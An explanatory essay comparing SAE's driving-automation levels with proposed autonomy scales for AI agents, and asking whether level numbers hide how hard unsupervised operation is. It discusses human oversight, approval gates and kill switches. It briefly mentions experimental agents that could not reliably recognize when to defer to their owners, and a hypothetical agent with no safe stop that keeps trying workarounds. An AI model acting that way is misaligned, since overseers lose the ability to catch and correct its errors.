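# Do autonomy levels for cars and AI agents hide how hard the final levels are?

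## The driving levels and the argument about them

The levels of driving automation are six categories, numbered 0 to 5, that describe how a person and a car's software share the work of driving. They range from Level 0, where the person does all of it, to Level 5, where the software does all of it on any road that a competent person could drive. SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, first published the levels in 2014 in a standard called J3016, which it now develops jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Carmakers, regulators and journalists use the numbers as shorthand for how advanced a system is. Researchers have begun to propose similar scales for AI agents, meaning software built on an AI model that plans and acts over many steps towards a goal.

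It is easy to assume that numbered levels are evenly spaced. A firm that has gone from Level 1 to Level 2 then seems to have covered a good part of the way to a driverless car, with a couple more steps of the same size left. If that assumption is wrong for cars, it may also be wrong for agents, and forecasts of when machines will work without human supervision could be badly off.

### The basic terms

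SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current version of the standard, defines the driving task (in full, the "dynamic driving task") as everything that someone must do in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. It excludes deciding where and when to go.

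The operating domain is the set of conditions a maker designed a feature for, such as road type, geographical area, weather, time of day or speed. It can be very small. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

Fallback is the response when the system fails or reaches the edge of its operating domain. A person may resume driving. Otherwise the person or the system has to bring the vehicle to a stable stop, called a "minimal risk condition" in the standard. A car that handles its own fallback might switch on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and call for help. A system can be able to drive without being able to handle fallback.

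A handover is the passing of control from machine to human during a task. In the standard, the system signals one with a "request to intervene", an alert to take over promptly, and must keep driving for at least several seconds afterward.

Two more terms apply to both cars and agents. In supervised operation, a human watches the machine as it acts and is responsible for catching its errors in time. In unsupervised operation, nobody has that responsibility.

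### Six levels, three questions

Most levels on the scale differ in who steers and controls speed, who watches the road and responds to it, and who provides the fallback. The top two levels differ in their operating domain.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Operating domain | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, no automation | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable | An ordinary car, with or without automatic emergency braking |
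| 1, driver assistance | Shared: the system does one of the two | Person | Person | Limited | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2, partial | System | Person | Person | Limited | Mercedes-Benz's MB.DRIVE Assist Pro |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Person | Limited | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited | Waymo's robotaxis |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited | None |

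The boundary between Levels 0 and 1 isn't obvious. Emergency braking is Level 0 because it acts only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role. Conventional cruise control is also Level 0 because it holds a speed without reacting to traffic. Adaptive cruise control is Level 1 because it continuously reacts to traffic, keeping a gap to the car in front.

Mercedes-Benz's Assist Pro, a Level 2 system, follows a whole navigation route through dense city traffic, changing lanes, turning at junctions and stopping at traffic lights, according to *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026). It has been available in China since the launch of the new CLA model, and is due in Germany and the US in the first half of 2027. A review, *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* (King, 2026), called it a "Level 2++"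 system. J3016 has no such category, and SAE International rules out qualified and fractional levels because they blur who is responsible for what. The car stays at Level 2 as long as the driver has to watch the road, however much of the route it can manage.

The driver's duty to supervise continuously ends between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 3 user may look away but remains the fallback, and has to stay receptive to a request to intervene and to obvious faults such as a burst tyre. SAE International illustrates the difference between being receptive and monitoring with a telephone, which a person can notice ringing without having monitored it. Level 3 has done poorly commercially. The Israeli car site icar reported in *מרצדס מסבירה מדוע ההבטחה לנהיגה אוטונומית הקדימה את זמנה* (2026) that the German luxury carmakers raced to offer it first, and that Mercedes-Benz celebrated winning and then backed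 out.

At Level 4, the human also stops being the fallback. According to the plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions*, to maintain safety, a Level 3 user has to drive when prompted, whereas a Level 4 user has to do so only to reach the destination. Someone asleep in a Level 4 car at the end of the motorway will miss the turning, but the car will still stop safely.

SAE International requires a Level 4 system to manage the fallback every time it is needed. Some Level 3 features can reach a safe stop without help wherever there is a clear shoulder, but they are still classed as Level 3 because they can't do so in every case.

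A car with nobody in the driver's seat may still be only Level 3, because since 2021 the standard has allowed for a remote person who takes over the driving on request. A Level 4 car remains Level 4 if a remote assistant only advises it when it is stuck, for instance by telling it that the object in its lane is an empty bag.

Level 5 removes the limits on the operating domain but leaves the three answers unchanged. The car can go wherever a typically skilled driver reasonably could in the same conditions, so it may still pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm. The important boundaries for deciding when a machine can do without a human are therefore the two on either side of Level 3.

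### Where the scale came from

Two earlier schemes influenced the debate. In May 2013 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, set out a scale from 0 to 4 in its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*. The top level, "full self-driving automation", roughly covered what SAE divides into Levels 4 and 5. At the time NHTSA knew of no prototype that could use public roads without a driver in the seat, ready to take control. SAE's committee largely adopted the German Federal Highway Research Institute's levels and added a Level 5.

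SAE International published the first version of its standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), on 16 January 2014, with detailed definitions only for the top three levels. The September 2016 revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), kept the names and numbers, tightened the definitions of the lower levels and made "operational design domain" the preferred term for a system's limits. That year the US transport department dropped the 2013 scale and told manufacturers to classify their systems by SAE's definitions, as Mobility Engineering reported in *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. The June 2018 revision, *J3016 201806* (2018), added a warning against reading the levels as a hierarchy. The 2021 revision, made jointly with ISO, clarified the line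 between Levels 3 and 4 and defined terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). Eley, King and colleagues review the standard's first ten years in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024). They describe how it began with technical vocabulary, then expanded to cover human roles and, later, fleet operations and remote assistance centres.

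### The argument, in five premises

The case that levels hide how hard the final steps are runs as follows.

1. Levels are ranks that say nothing about the distance between them.
2. Developers measure progress at the lower levels while a human catches the system's errors.
3. Removing the human demands far rarer failures, and a new kind of proof that they are so rare.
4. For cars, this made the last step much longer than the earlier ones suggested.
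5. AI agents share these features.

If all five hold, a scale of agent autonomy will make unsupervised operation look closer than it is, and steady progress through the supervised levels will be a poor guide to when it arrives.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. SAE International describes level assignments as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they are labels with no implied order of merit, technical sophistication or deployment. By that description even "rank" is too strong, but the word is fair because each step from 0 to 4 passes some duty from the person to the machine. Ranks can't be meaningfully subtracted, though, and nothing in the definitions makes the move from 2 to 3 the same size as the move from 3 to 4.

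Depending on where it operates, a lower-level system can be harder to build than a higher-level one. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, and SAE International notes that a Level 3 system on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is much more technically demanding. The remaining dispute is whether the level numbers mislead anyone in practice.

Premises 2 and 3 belong together, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles, and an attentive driver catches 99 out of 100 of them. One mistake then gets through every 100,000 miles. Without the driver, the system has to be a hundred times more reliable to match that record. Engineers would call this two more "nines", since each added nine cuts failures tenfold.

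Removing the driver also changes the evidence developers need. With a driver on board, they can count interventions, when the human takes over or corrects the system, and these happen often enough to learn from. Once the driver is gone, developers have to show that a very rare event is rare enough, and 10,000 uneventful miles are weak evidence about an event expected once in 100,000. A system's level doesn't show whether they have done this, because SAE International has manufacturers assign levels by design intent. A prototype robotaxi with a test driver ready to grab the wheel is already Level 4.

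Premise 4 is a historical claim, and the record up to 2026 is mixed. Waymo skipped the supervised levels as products and aimed directly for driverless operation, which suggests that the lower levels were never necessary steps. Tesla started with supervised driving and now runs cars with nobody on board to take over, which suggests that the lower levels can be steps. It remains open whether Tesla took longer than its early progress implied. A defender of premise 4 needs to show that it did, but can concede that the lower levels can be steps.

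Premise 5 is an analogy and probably the easiest premise to attack. A coding agent's mistake can sometimes be undone before it does harm, while a car's often can't, so the premise may well hold for only some agents.

### The rival view

The opposing position is that automation progresses continuously and that the lower levels are real steps towards the upper ones. NHTSA took a version of this position in 2013, when it called the new technologies "part of a continuum of vehicle control automation" and the crash-avoidance systems of the day the "building blocks" of a possible driverless car. But the agency also thought it too soon to judge whether a car could ever drive itself safely in all conditions. Popular accounts tend to omit that caution. ANSI's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation*, a short explainer from the US standards body, says the degree of automation rises "on a gradient" with the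 level.

SAE's own early material could support either the view that the levels would be reached in order or the view that they need not be. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary sheet for the first version, offered "categorical distinctions for a step-wise progression through the levels" but also stated that the levels "imply no particular order of market introduction".

The rival view has solid engineering behind it. The levels apply to features, not whole cars, and SAE International observes that one vehicle may offer a Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and a Level 4 parking feature, all running on much of the same hardware and software. Better perception or planning code could improve all four at once. On this view, supervised driving is useful practice for unsupervised driving, and each supervised kilometre helps engineers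 find the remaining failures.

A defender of continuity can also accept premise 3 but deny that it implies a jump. Suppose a system's failures halve every year. What it can do (its capability) improves smoothly, but how much it may do without asking (its permission) changes abruptly on the day failures become rare enough for someone to remove the driver. That change would look like a leap to someone who tracked only permission, though they could have predicted its date from the failure rate.

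The two sides can agree that driverless operation needs much rarer failures than supervised operation does. They disagree about whether people could predict from progress under supervision how long the rest would take. For forecasting, the step counts as a discontinuity only if it took much longer than the earlier rate of progress suggested. A tenfold reduction in failures might therefore qualify if it stalled for a decade, while a hundredfold reduction that arrived on schedule would not.

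## What a level number says and what it leaves out

Forecasting from past progress requires a unit to measure it. For driving, the obvious candidate is the level number. Whether it works depends on the kind of scale the levels form.

### Order without distance

Statisticians sort scales by the comparisons they allow. On a nominal scale the numbers are only names, like bus route numbers. An ordinal scale adds only order, so a runner ranked second may have finished a tenth of a second behind the winner or ten minutes behind. On an interval scale the steps are also equal, so warming from 10°C to 20°C is the same change as warming from 20°C to 30°C.

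Describing a Level 4 car as 80% of the way to Level 5 assumes that the levels are equally spaced, as on an interval scale. The driving levels form an ordinal scale, which gives only their order. If they were numbered 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, every definition would still hold, but the same car would be 4% of the way to the top level.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter for a forecast. Suppose a developer can't release a system at a given level until it reaches a certain number of miles between serious failures, and the required number rises unevenly from level to level. Suppose also that the engineers cut the failure rate tenfold every year.

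| Level | Required miles between failures | Increase over the level below | Years needed for the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | – | – |
| 2 | 100 | 10 times | 1 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 100 times | 2 |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 10,000 times | 4 |

The developer reaches Level 3 three years after Level 1. A forecaster who counts levels sees two steps in three years and expects Level 4 in another 18 months, but it takes four years. A forecaster who counts tenfold improvements sees three of seven done in three years and correctly expects the other four to take four years. The engineers worked at the same pace throughout, so the first forecaster was wrong only because of the choice of unit.

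The figures are invented, and the level definitions would fit equally well with the opposite pattern, where the largest gap is at the bottom. Premise 1 is true in this sense.

### The wording of the standard

SAE International goes further than premise 1 requires by calling the levels nominal. The numbers "do not specify or imply hierarchy", so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. A level is also not a test result, and SAE International considers it impossible to specify a set of tests that would conclusively verify a feature's level. A feature designed for Level 5 doesn't automatically drop to Level 4 if it meets a road it can't handle.

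The word "nominal" fits other passages less well. SAE International still lists, among its committee's additions to the German scheme, distinctions that provide for "a step-wise progression through the levels", the same wording it used in 2014. The Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, an industry research group whose work fed into the standard, stated in its *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* that higher levels include the functional capabilities of lower ones. Purely nominal labels, such as bus route numbers, don't imply that kind of inclusion. "Ordinal" seems the fairer description, provided the levels are ordered by the duties handed over, not by difficulty.

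Even that order changes meaning at the last step, because levels up to 4 differ in how roles are divided, while Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in its operating domain. SAE International treats the division of roles and the operating domain as independent, but says it combined them into one set of levels for simplicity. A full description therefore needs both a level and an operating domain, which SAE International together calls a "usage specification". In everyday use, people quote only the level, even though a feature that parks a car by itself and a vehicle that delivers supplies around a business district can both be Level 4.

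### Templeton's case against the levels

Brad Templeton, a consultant who had worked on Google's driverless car project, criticized the levels much more broadly in Robohub's *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (2018), published soon after fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla vehicles. He objected that the levels define a car by what the human does in it, which he compared to defining the first motor cars by the role of the horse. He also thought that numbering the levels implied that companies would build them in order, each on top of the last. In his view, the worst problem was that the scheme made official doctrine out of a guess that driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, was the foundation of the driverless car.

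Templeton offers good evidence that the levels did not arrive in numerical order. The first automated vehicle deployed commercially was the Navia, a low-speed shuttle with no user controls, which would count as Level 4. Tesla's Autopilot, by Templeton's account the first commercial Level 2 system, came later and used entirely different technology. Driverless prototypes had already finished races run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in the desert in 2005 and on an urban course in 2007. The rules barred teams from sending their cars any signal except one to abort.

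Templeton recalled that when Google pushed Nevada to pass the first law on driverless cars, carmakers insisted that the law had nothing to do with them, and the state exempted their driver-assistance projects. Many people at those companies later came to like the idea of a progression from driver assistance to driverless cars, he wrote, because it meant their existing expertise had put them on the right course. Outside the car industry, almost everyone went straight for driverless operation, with Tesla and the vision company Mobileye among the exceptions.

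The Navia shows that the levels don't launch in a fixed order. It is weaker evidence about difficulty, because a slow shuttle and a motorway assistant have such different operating domains. In the same domain, such as every street in one city at normal speeds, a Level 4 system has to do everything a Level 2 system does, and also watch the road and handle its own fallback. Within a single domain, a higher level is therefore probably a harder problem, with a possible exception for Level 3 because of its handovers, but the number doesn't show how much harder.

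Templeton's claim about foundations is the most contestable of the three. He argued that driverless cars come from different ways of thinking than driver-assistance systems, and are not those systems made 10, 100 or even 1,000 times better. He named Tesla as the most prominent dissenter, and Tesla later moved from supervised driving to cars with nobody on board to take over, which counts against the strong form of his view. But he acknowledged that the two kinds of system shared radars and computer-vision tools, and wrote only that gradually improving driver assistance was far from certain to produce a driverless car.

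Templeton explained how the levels could have contributed to the deaths but gave no measurements. Drivers who think they have "almost a robocar" may watch the road less. He thought the levels' contribution was small but real, and gave carmakers a good share of the blame for the confusion.

Other writers have since found people treating the levels as steps toward full autonomy. Jalopnik's *Lots Of People Seem To Completely Misunderstand The Autonomy Levels* (2021) collected replies from readers who defended Tesla's Level 2 system as a necessary step to Level 5, and told them they had misunderstood the standard. The article partly blamed the word "level" and suggested "class" instead. The article is right that no company has to sell a Level 2 product first, but several of those readers were arguing that human interventions in supervised cars supply the data to train a driverless one. That is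 a claim about machine learning, and the definitions in J3016 cannot refute it. The article partly concedes this when it says that Level 2 cars may be great for gathering data.

Carmakers as well as laypeople make the mistake of treating the levels as a ladder. Philip Koopman, a vehicle-safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *What Happens After The Industry's JohnnyCab Adventure?* (2022) that carmakers retreating from robotaxis would describe their plans as a climb from Level 2 to 3 to 4, which he said had always been their narrative.

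### An older quarrel about levels

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank introduced levels of automation in a 1978 study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, long before SAE adopted the idea. Their scale had ten levels, from a human who makes every decision to a computer that decides and acts without having to inform the human. It graded how much authority the computer had over decisions, so a computer could rank high while doing the job badly.

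Forty years later Sheridan explained that he had never meant levels as "a prescription for designing automation", according to *Unsafe At Any Level*, an essay by researchers who study how people work with automation in aviation and the military. He also cited the driving categories as an example of levels that don't suit their setting. The essay itself criticizes levels for specifying who does what but neglecting how people and automation should work together.

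Automation also creates new work for the human. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (2018), by Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues at the MIT AgeLab, lists the added tasks. A person using automation may have to monitor how well it is performing, respond to its messages, and judge whether conditions suit it. SAE International includes supervising the system, answering its requests and deciding when to engage it among the human's roles at various levels. The level number alone doesn't show these tasks, so moving up a level can look as if it only reduces the human's work when it also adds some.

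A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), recommended that the military abandon the levels. One machine can be at several levels at once, because it may do some tasks with a human closely involved and others without. The human's involvement can also change between phases of a mission. And developers who used levels as a roadmap concentrated on the machine and neglected the human working with it, so they produced particular functions instead of "overall resilient capability".

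The task force proposed that designers ask three questions about each design instead of using levels. The first is which decisions the computer makes and which ones people make at each rank, from vehicle operator to mission commander. The second is how that division changes over the course of a mission. The third is what the design sacrifices, for instance when tuning a system for expected situations makes it brittle in unexpected ones.

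Templeton and the Defense Science Board both wanted to drop levels, but for nearly opposite reasons. Templeton thought that consecutive numbers concealed a difference in kind, while the Board's task force thought that discrete levels put false boundaries on a continuum from full human control to high-level oversight. They disagreed partly because they were writing about different systems. The task force assumed that humans supervise all autonomous military systems to some degree, so its continuum stops short of driving with no human supervision, the point that matters most for driverless cars. Its objections to levels are sound, but they don't support Templeton's claim of a difference in kind.

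### The defence

Someone involved in the 2021 revision of SAE's J3016 told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), an SAE magazine, that the standard is a convention which "could be other than it is" but is at least comprehensive and internally coherent. The interviewee added that critics couldn't even have these arguments without its framework and language.

Lawmakers who want to regulate self-driving cars need to say which cars they mean, and insurers and buyers need to know whether the person in the driver's seat is still driving. The plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* treats a level and an operating domain together as the developer's promise to the public about a feature. On that reading, the number isn't defective for leaving out difficulty, because the terms of a promise don't normally include how hard it will be to keep.

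The defence is weaker on public communication. SAE International intended the standard to be useful in the media and public discourse as well as in engineering and law, so it bears some responsibility for popular misreadings.

### Proposed replacements

Most of the proposed replacements have fewer categories, and they disagree mainly about Level 3.

| Scheme | Categories | Where Level 3 goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
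| SAE International's own grouping | Driver support (Levels 1 and 2); automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) | Automated driving |
| Templeton | Driver assistance; robocars, subdivided by operating domain | Left out, as a passing phase |
| Koopman, 2021 version | Assistive; supervised; automated; autonomous; plus road testing | Supervised |
| MIT AgeLab | Driving; riding | Driving, since the person must stay ready |

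Koopman designed the modes in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (2021) for public discussion and left SAE's levels to engineers. In assistive mode, the human drives with help. In supervised mode, the vehicle drives and the human watches. In automated mode, nobody has to watch the road, but a responsible person still checks that children are buckled in and deals with the aftermath of a crash. In autonomous mode, the vehicle must handle those duties too. Koopman's later version has four categories, which autoevolution's *AV safety expert proposes a new classification for autonomy levels* lists as driver assistance, supervised automation, autonomous operation and vehicle testing.

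SAE's scheme puts both a finished robotaxi and a prototype that still depends on a trained safety driver at Level 4. The testing category separates the two, which makes it the most useful addition for judging progress.

The AgeLab group, working with the American non-profit Consumer Reports, tested its alternative in online surveys in July 2018. *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, by Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, reports 292 usable responses from experienced drivers with a mean age in the low sixties. SAE's names and definitions for the six levels were shown to 111 of them, and the other 181 saw one of three sets of plainer names with simpler definitions. For each type of automation, respondents ticked the tasks they would still have to perform: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the environment, responding in an emergency, or none.

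The plainer wording did no better overall. The best-scoring new name for each type produced significantly more accurate answers than its SAE counterpart for two types, significantly less accurate answers for two, and no significant difference for the others. "Assisted Driving" did better than SAE's "Driver Assistance", but "Conditional Self-Driving" did much worse than "High Driving Automation". The mean accuracy score was 2.77. The conference paper gives the maximum as four and the longer white paper gives it as five, though the scores are the same in both. Random guessing would average 2 out of 4 or 2.5 out of 5, so respondents did at most somewhat better than chance.

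People were most accurate at the two ends of the scale, so Seppelt and colleagues suggested telling consumers only whether they are "driving" or "riding". This inference is sensible, but the surveys didn't test a scale with only those two labels. NHTSA has since taken a partial step in that direction with a consumer chart that keeps the six numbers and adds captions such as "You drive, you monitor".

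### How much of the fault is the scheme's

SAE International never claimed that its levels were equal steps, and it explicitly warned against reading the numbers as grades, so Level 4 shouldn't be taken to mean four-fifths of the way to full automation. But the committee is partly to blame for the impression that the levels form a ladder. It chose consecutive numbers when it could have used names or letters, and it kept a phrase about step-wise progression in the same document that denies the levels are a hierarchy. A disclaimer on page 36 of a 41-page technical standard was never likely to correct the impression that the numbering creates.

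The evidence is much weaker on how many people forecast progress by counting levels. It consists of readers' comments, carmakers' messaging and critics' impressions. The AgeLab surveys tested whether people knew their duties under each name, but not how far apart they thought the levels were.

Better names would help drivers more than they would help forecasters. A passenger can tell from the name "Riding" that nobody in the car has to watch the road. But no scheme in the table includes a failure rate or the amount of driving it was measured over, so a forecaster couldn't use any of them to tell whether a company whose cars still need watching is one year or ten years from removing the driver.

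## What the proposed scales for AI agents measure

The main scales for AI agents don't include a failure rate either. Most grade how much a person is involved in the agent's work, and a few grade what the agent can do. Several also reuse the level numbers from the driving scale for quite different arrangements. In one scale, a "level 4" agent needs a person's approval for important actions, while in another it runs with nobody checking its steps.

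### Seven scales compared

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by the role its user plays. At level 1 the user is an operator, who runs the work and asks the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work with the agent. At level 3 the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences. At level 4 the user is an approver, who steps in only when the agent gets stuck or needs a sign-off. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read an activity log and use an emergency off-switch.

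*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence, instead names its levels after the AI's role: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and finally agent. This can cause confusion, because the "consultant" is the AI at level 2 of this scale but the human at level 3 of the scale by Feng and colleagues.

Three other scales build on the driving levels for cars. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted SAE's categories into grades A.0 to A.5, based on how much a system can do without its "principal", the person or group it acts for. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, extended the driving levels to robots and software that work in teams with people. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, copied the six-level structure of J3016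 for companies that deploy agents. Reavis, who runs the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offered the scale as a draft for discussion.

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues, who work for the oil company ExxonMobil, use two scales side by side, A1 to A5 for what an agent may do and C1 to C5 for what it can do. OpenAI had an internal list of five stages, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations.

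| Scale | What it grades | The human's job at level 4 | What the top level requires | Step at which a human stops catching errors | Driving level that its level 4 resembles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Approves consequential actions, clears blockages | No user involvement beyond logs and an off-switch | 4 to 5 | 3 |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | Gives guidance and feedback, or does sub-tasks | Aligned behaviour without continuous oversight | 4 to 5 | None closely |
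| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Tasks done without the principal | Oversees the system outside set circumstances | All tasks, with no oversight | 3 to 4 in set circumstances, 4 to 5 elsewhere | 4 by intention, 3 by wording |
| Mirsky | Freedom to decide without a human teammate | May override the agent | Full autonomy in all conditions | 3 to 4, apart from optional overrides | 4 |
| Reavis | Human approval and supervision | Watches for anomalies and intervenes | The AI sets its own goals | 4 to 5 | 2 |
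| Zheng and colleagues | Permission and capability, separately | Sets goals and limits, handles exceptions | The agent runs operations within policies set beforehand | 3 to 4 | 3 |
| OpenAI, as listed by Axios | The kind of work the AI can do | Not stated | Doing the work of an organization | Not stated | None |

The matches in the last column are approximate because driving is one continuous task, while an agent's work often comes in separate actions that a person can approve one at a time. Still, the same number corresponds to the human roles at three different driving levels.

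### Level 4 with and without a human

A level 4 agent on the scale by Feng and colleagues still depends on a person, whereas a Level 4 car has no human fallback. Their example is an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI. It collects its sources, but asks the user for a password when it meets a login screen and for a key when an analysis tool needs one. Before it compiles the report, it proposes a format and waits for the user to confirm. The user can also list in advance the actions that need approval. Someone must therefore be available to respond, as in a Level 3 car, and approval can catch errors only if that person checks what the agent proposes.

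Their level 5 is the closest match to a Level 4 car, since no human helps in either case. But J3016 also requires a Level 4 car to handle its own failures, while an agent counts as level 5 as long as its user has no way to take part. An agent could therefore be level 5 even if it has no safe way to stop and responds to every obstacle by trying something else.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel lost the same requirement when they adapted the driving scale. At A.4, a system performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and the principal keeps oversight for when those circumstances don't hold. A Level 4 car, however, must manage alone when it leaves its operating domain. They nevertheless rate a Waymo robotaxi A.4, and their summary of the driving standard correctly says that Level 4 needs no driver intervention.

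They do add three grades, for an agent's effect on its environment, the complexity of its goals and the range of its tasks. These make up for some of what the autonomy grade leaves out. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that could operate a computer, both get A.3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo gets only 1 out of 5 for its effect on the environment, because it can't affect anything beyond a game, while Claude gets 3.

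Of the proposed scales, Mirsky's follows the driving levels most closely. At level 3, a surgical robot stitches a wound by itself but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. At level 4, a warehouse robot manages stock inside a fenced building, and supervisors may redirect it. Level 5 removes the constraints, as with a digital farm manager that plans planting, irrigation and harvests without human oversight. To reach level 3, an agent must be able to decide when to hand control back. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) used that criterion to place the agents in its experiments at level 2, because they couldn't reliably recognize when to defer to their owner.

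On Reavis's scale, human supervision falls and then rises. A person approves each action at level 1 and each plan at level 2. A level 3 agent works alone within fixed boundaries, such as approving expenses up to $1,000, and passes larger ones to a human. At level 4 the boundaries widen, and people monitor the agent, possibly around the clock, with a kill switch ready. The driver of a Level 2 car does a similar job, watching continuously and stepping in when something looks wrong. A reader who knows J3016 would expect a level 4 agent to need no such supervision.

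Zheng and colleagues mark most clearly where supervision ends. At A3, "eyes on", humans supervise an agent's actions, which must be approved, reversible or otherwise safeguarded. At A4, "mind on", people set the goals and limits beforehand and no longer approve individual steps, even ones that can't be undone. Zheng and colleagues expect failures at A4 to come more often from bad design or specification than from mistakes in execution. A4 still resembles Level 3 for cars because people stay available for exceptions. A5, "mind off", hands over the authority to make operating decisions.

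OpenAI's stages don't define the human's role at all. PYMNTS, also drawing on Bloomberg's report, describes the third stage as systems that can spend several days acting for a user, but doesn't say whether anyone checks their work during that time. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) classes the stages as a measure of the complexity of tasks an AI can perform, and points out that a system at the top stage could still be a tool. For example, a company could have an AI do the work of a whole department while employees check every page.

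Several of these writers single out the top level as dangerous. Reavis considers it unfit for companies to deploy today. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think it undesirable unless the system's effects are contained and its abilities are limited and robustly aligned. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) oppose building any agent at the top level of their own scale, which rises as users give less input and developers write less of the code.

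These warnings are about risk, not about how long the last step will take, which is what a forecaster needs to know. Morris and colleagues do caution that progress between their levels of capability may be "nonlinear", but their example is a system that might reach the next level sooner because it learns how to learn new skills.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as how far its developers intend it to work without its user. Their most important claim is that developers choose the level of autonomy, and can choose it separately from the agent's capability. Capability limits how well an agent will do at a given level but doesn't determine the level.

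They show this with an example agent that has the same model, tools, computer and research request at all five levels. The developers change only how far they let the user take part. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code while the user does the research. At level 2, it drafts a plan, and the user edits it and takes over some of the tasks. At level 3, it does most of the work but asks which studies deserve a closer look. At level 4, it asks only for access and approval, and at level 5, it delivers a finished report.

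A developer can also choose a high level for a weak agent. A program whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody supervising it. Deleting the code that asks for approval would likewise turn an unreliable level 4 agent into a level 5 agent without making it any more reliable.

A developer can therefore give an agent a high level simply by choosing to, so the level is not evidence that the agent is ready for it. J3016 has a similar weakness because it relies on design intent, but a carmaker who claims Level 4 at least claims that the car will handle its own fallback, and a crash can show that claim to be false. A developer who claims level 5 for an agent claims only that the user can't intervene, which the developer can make true by removing the user's controls.

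In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents. They rated Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, at level 4 to 5, the highest in the index. They found no agent-specific safety evaluation, outside testing or benchmark results for Comet, but they relied on public information, so Perplexity may have done tests that it didn't publish. Only four of the 30 products had agent-specific safety evaluations.

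Moving an agent to a different level may take little more than a change of settings. Businesses use HubSpot's Breeze to build agents for office work. These agents need approval for their actions by default, but customers can configure that requirement, so the same product can supply both supervised and unsupervised agents. Staufer and colleagues place Breeze agents at level 5 when they run on automatic triggers, such as a change in a database.

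Individual users make similar choices. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires approval of every action unless the user changes the settings. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work nearly doubled in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. This increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concluded that better models weren't the only cause. People can also give a tool more permission because they come to trust it or simply get used to it.

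The levels are still useful. An agent that acts without approval can do more damage before anyone notices, so its level is a good reason to ask for evidence, though the level is not itself that evidence. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels this way, calling for more rigorous controls as autonomy rises.

### Does capability set a limit?

Morris and colleagues tie autonomy more closely to capability. They rank AI systems by comparing them with skilled adults. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A general system must meet a rank's threshold on most cognitive tasks to qualify for it. Each rank makes new ways of working with people possible. Level 4 autonomy will likely need an expert general system, and level 5 an exceptional or superhuman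 one.

They agree that designers should choose the level, and that the best choice is often below the maximum. They disagree about whether a system can have a high level without the capability to match. The calculator program shows that it can, if autonomy only means the absence of a user. Morris and colleagues require more of a level 5 agent, which must act in an aligned way without continuous oversight and know when to consult people. That is why their 2023 table listed autonomous personal assistants as not yet unlocked, while products such as Comet could reach the top of the other scale two years later.

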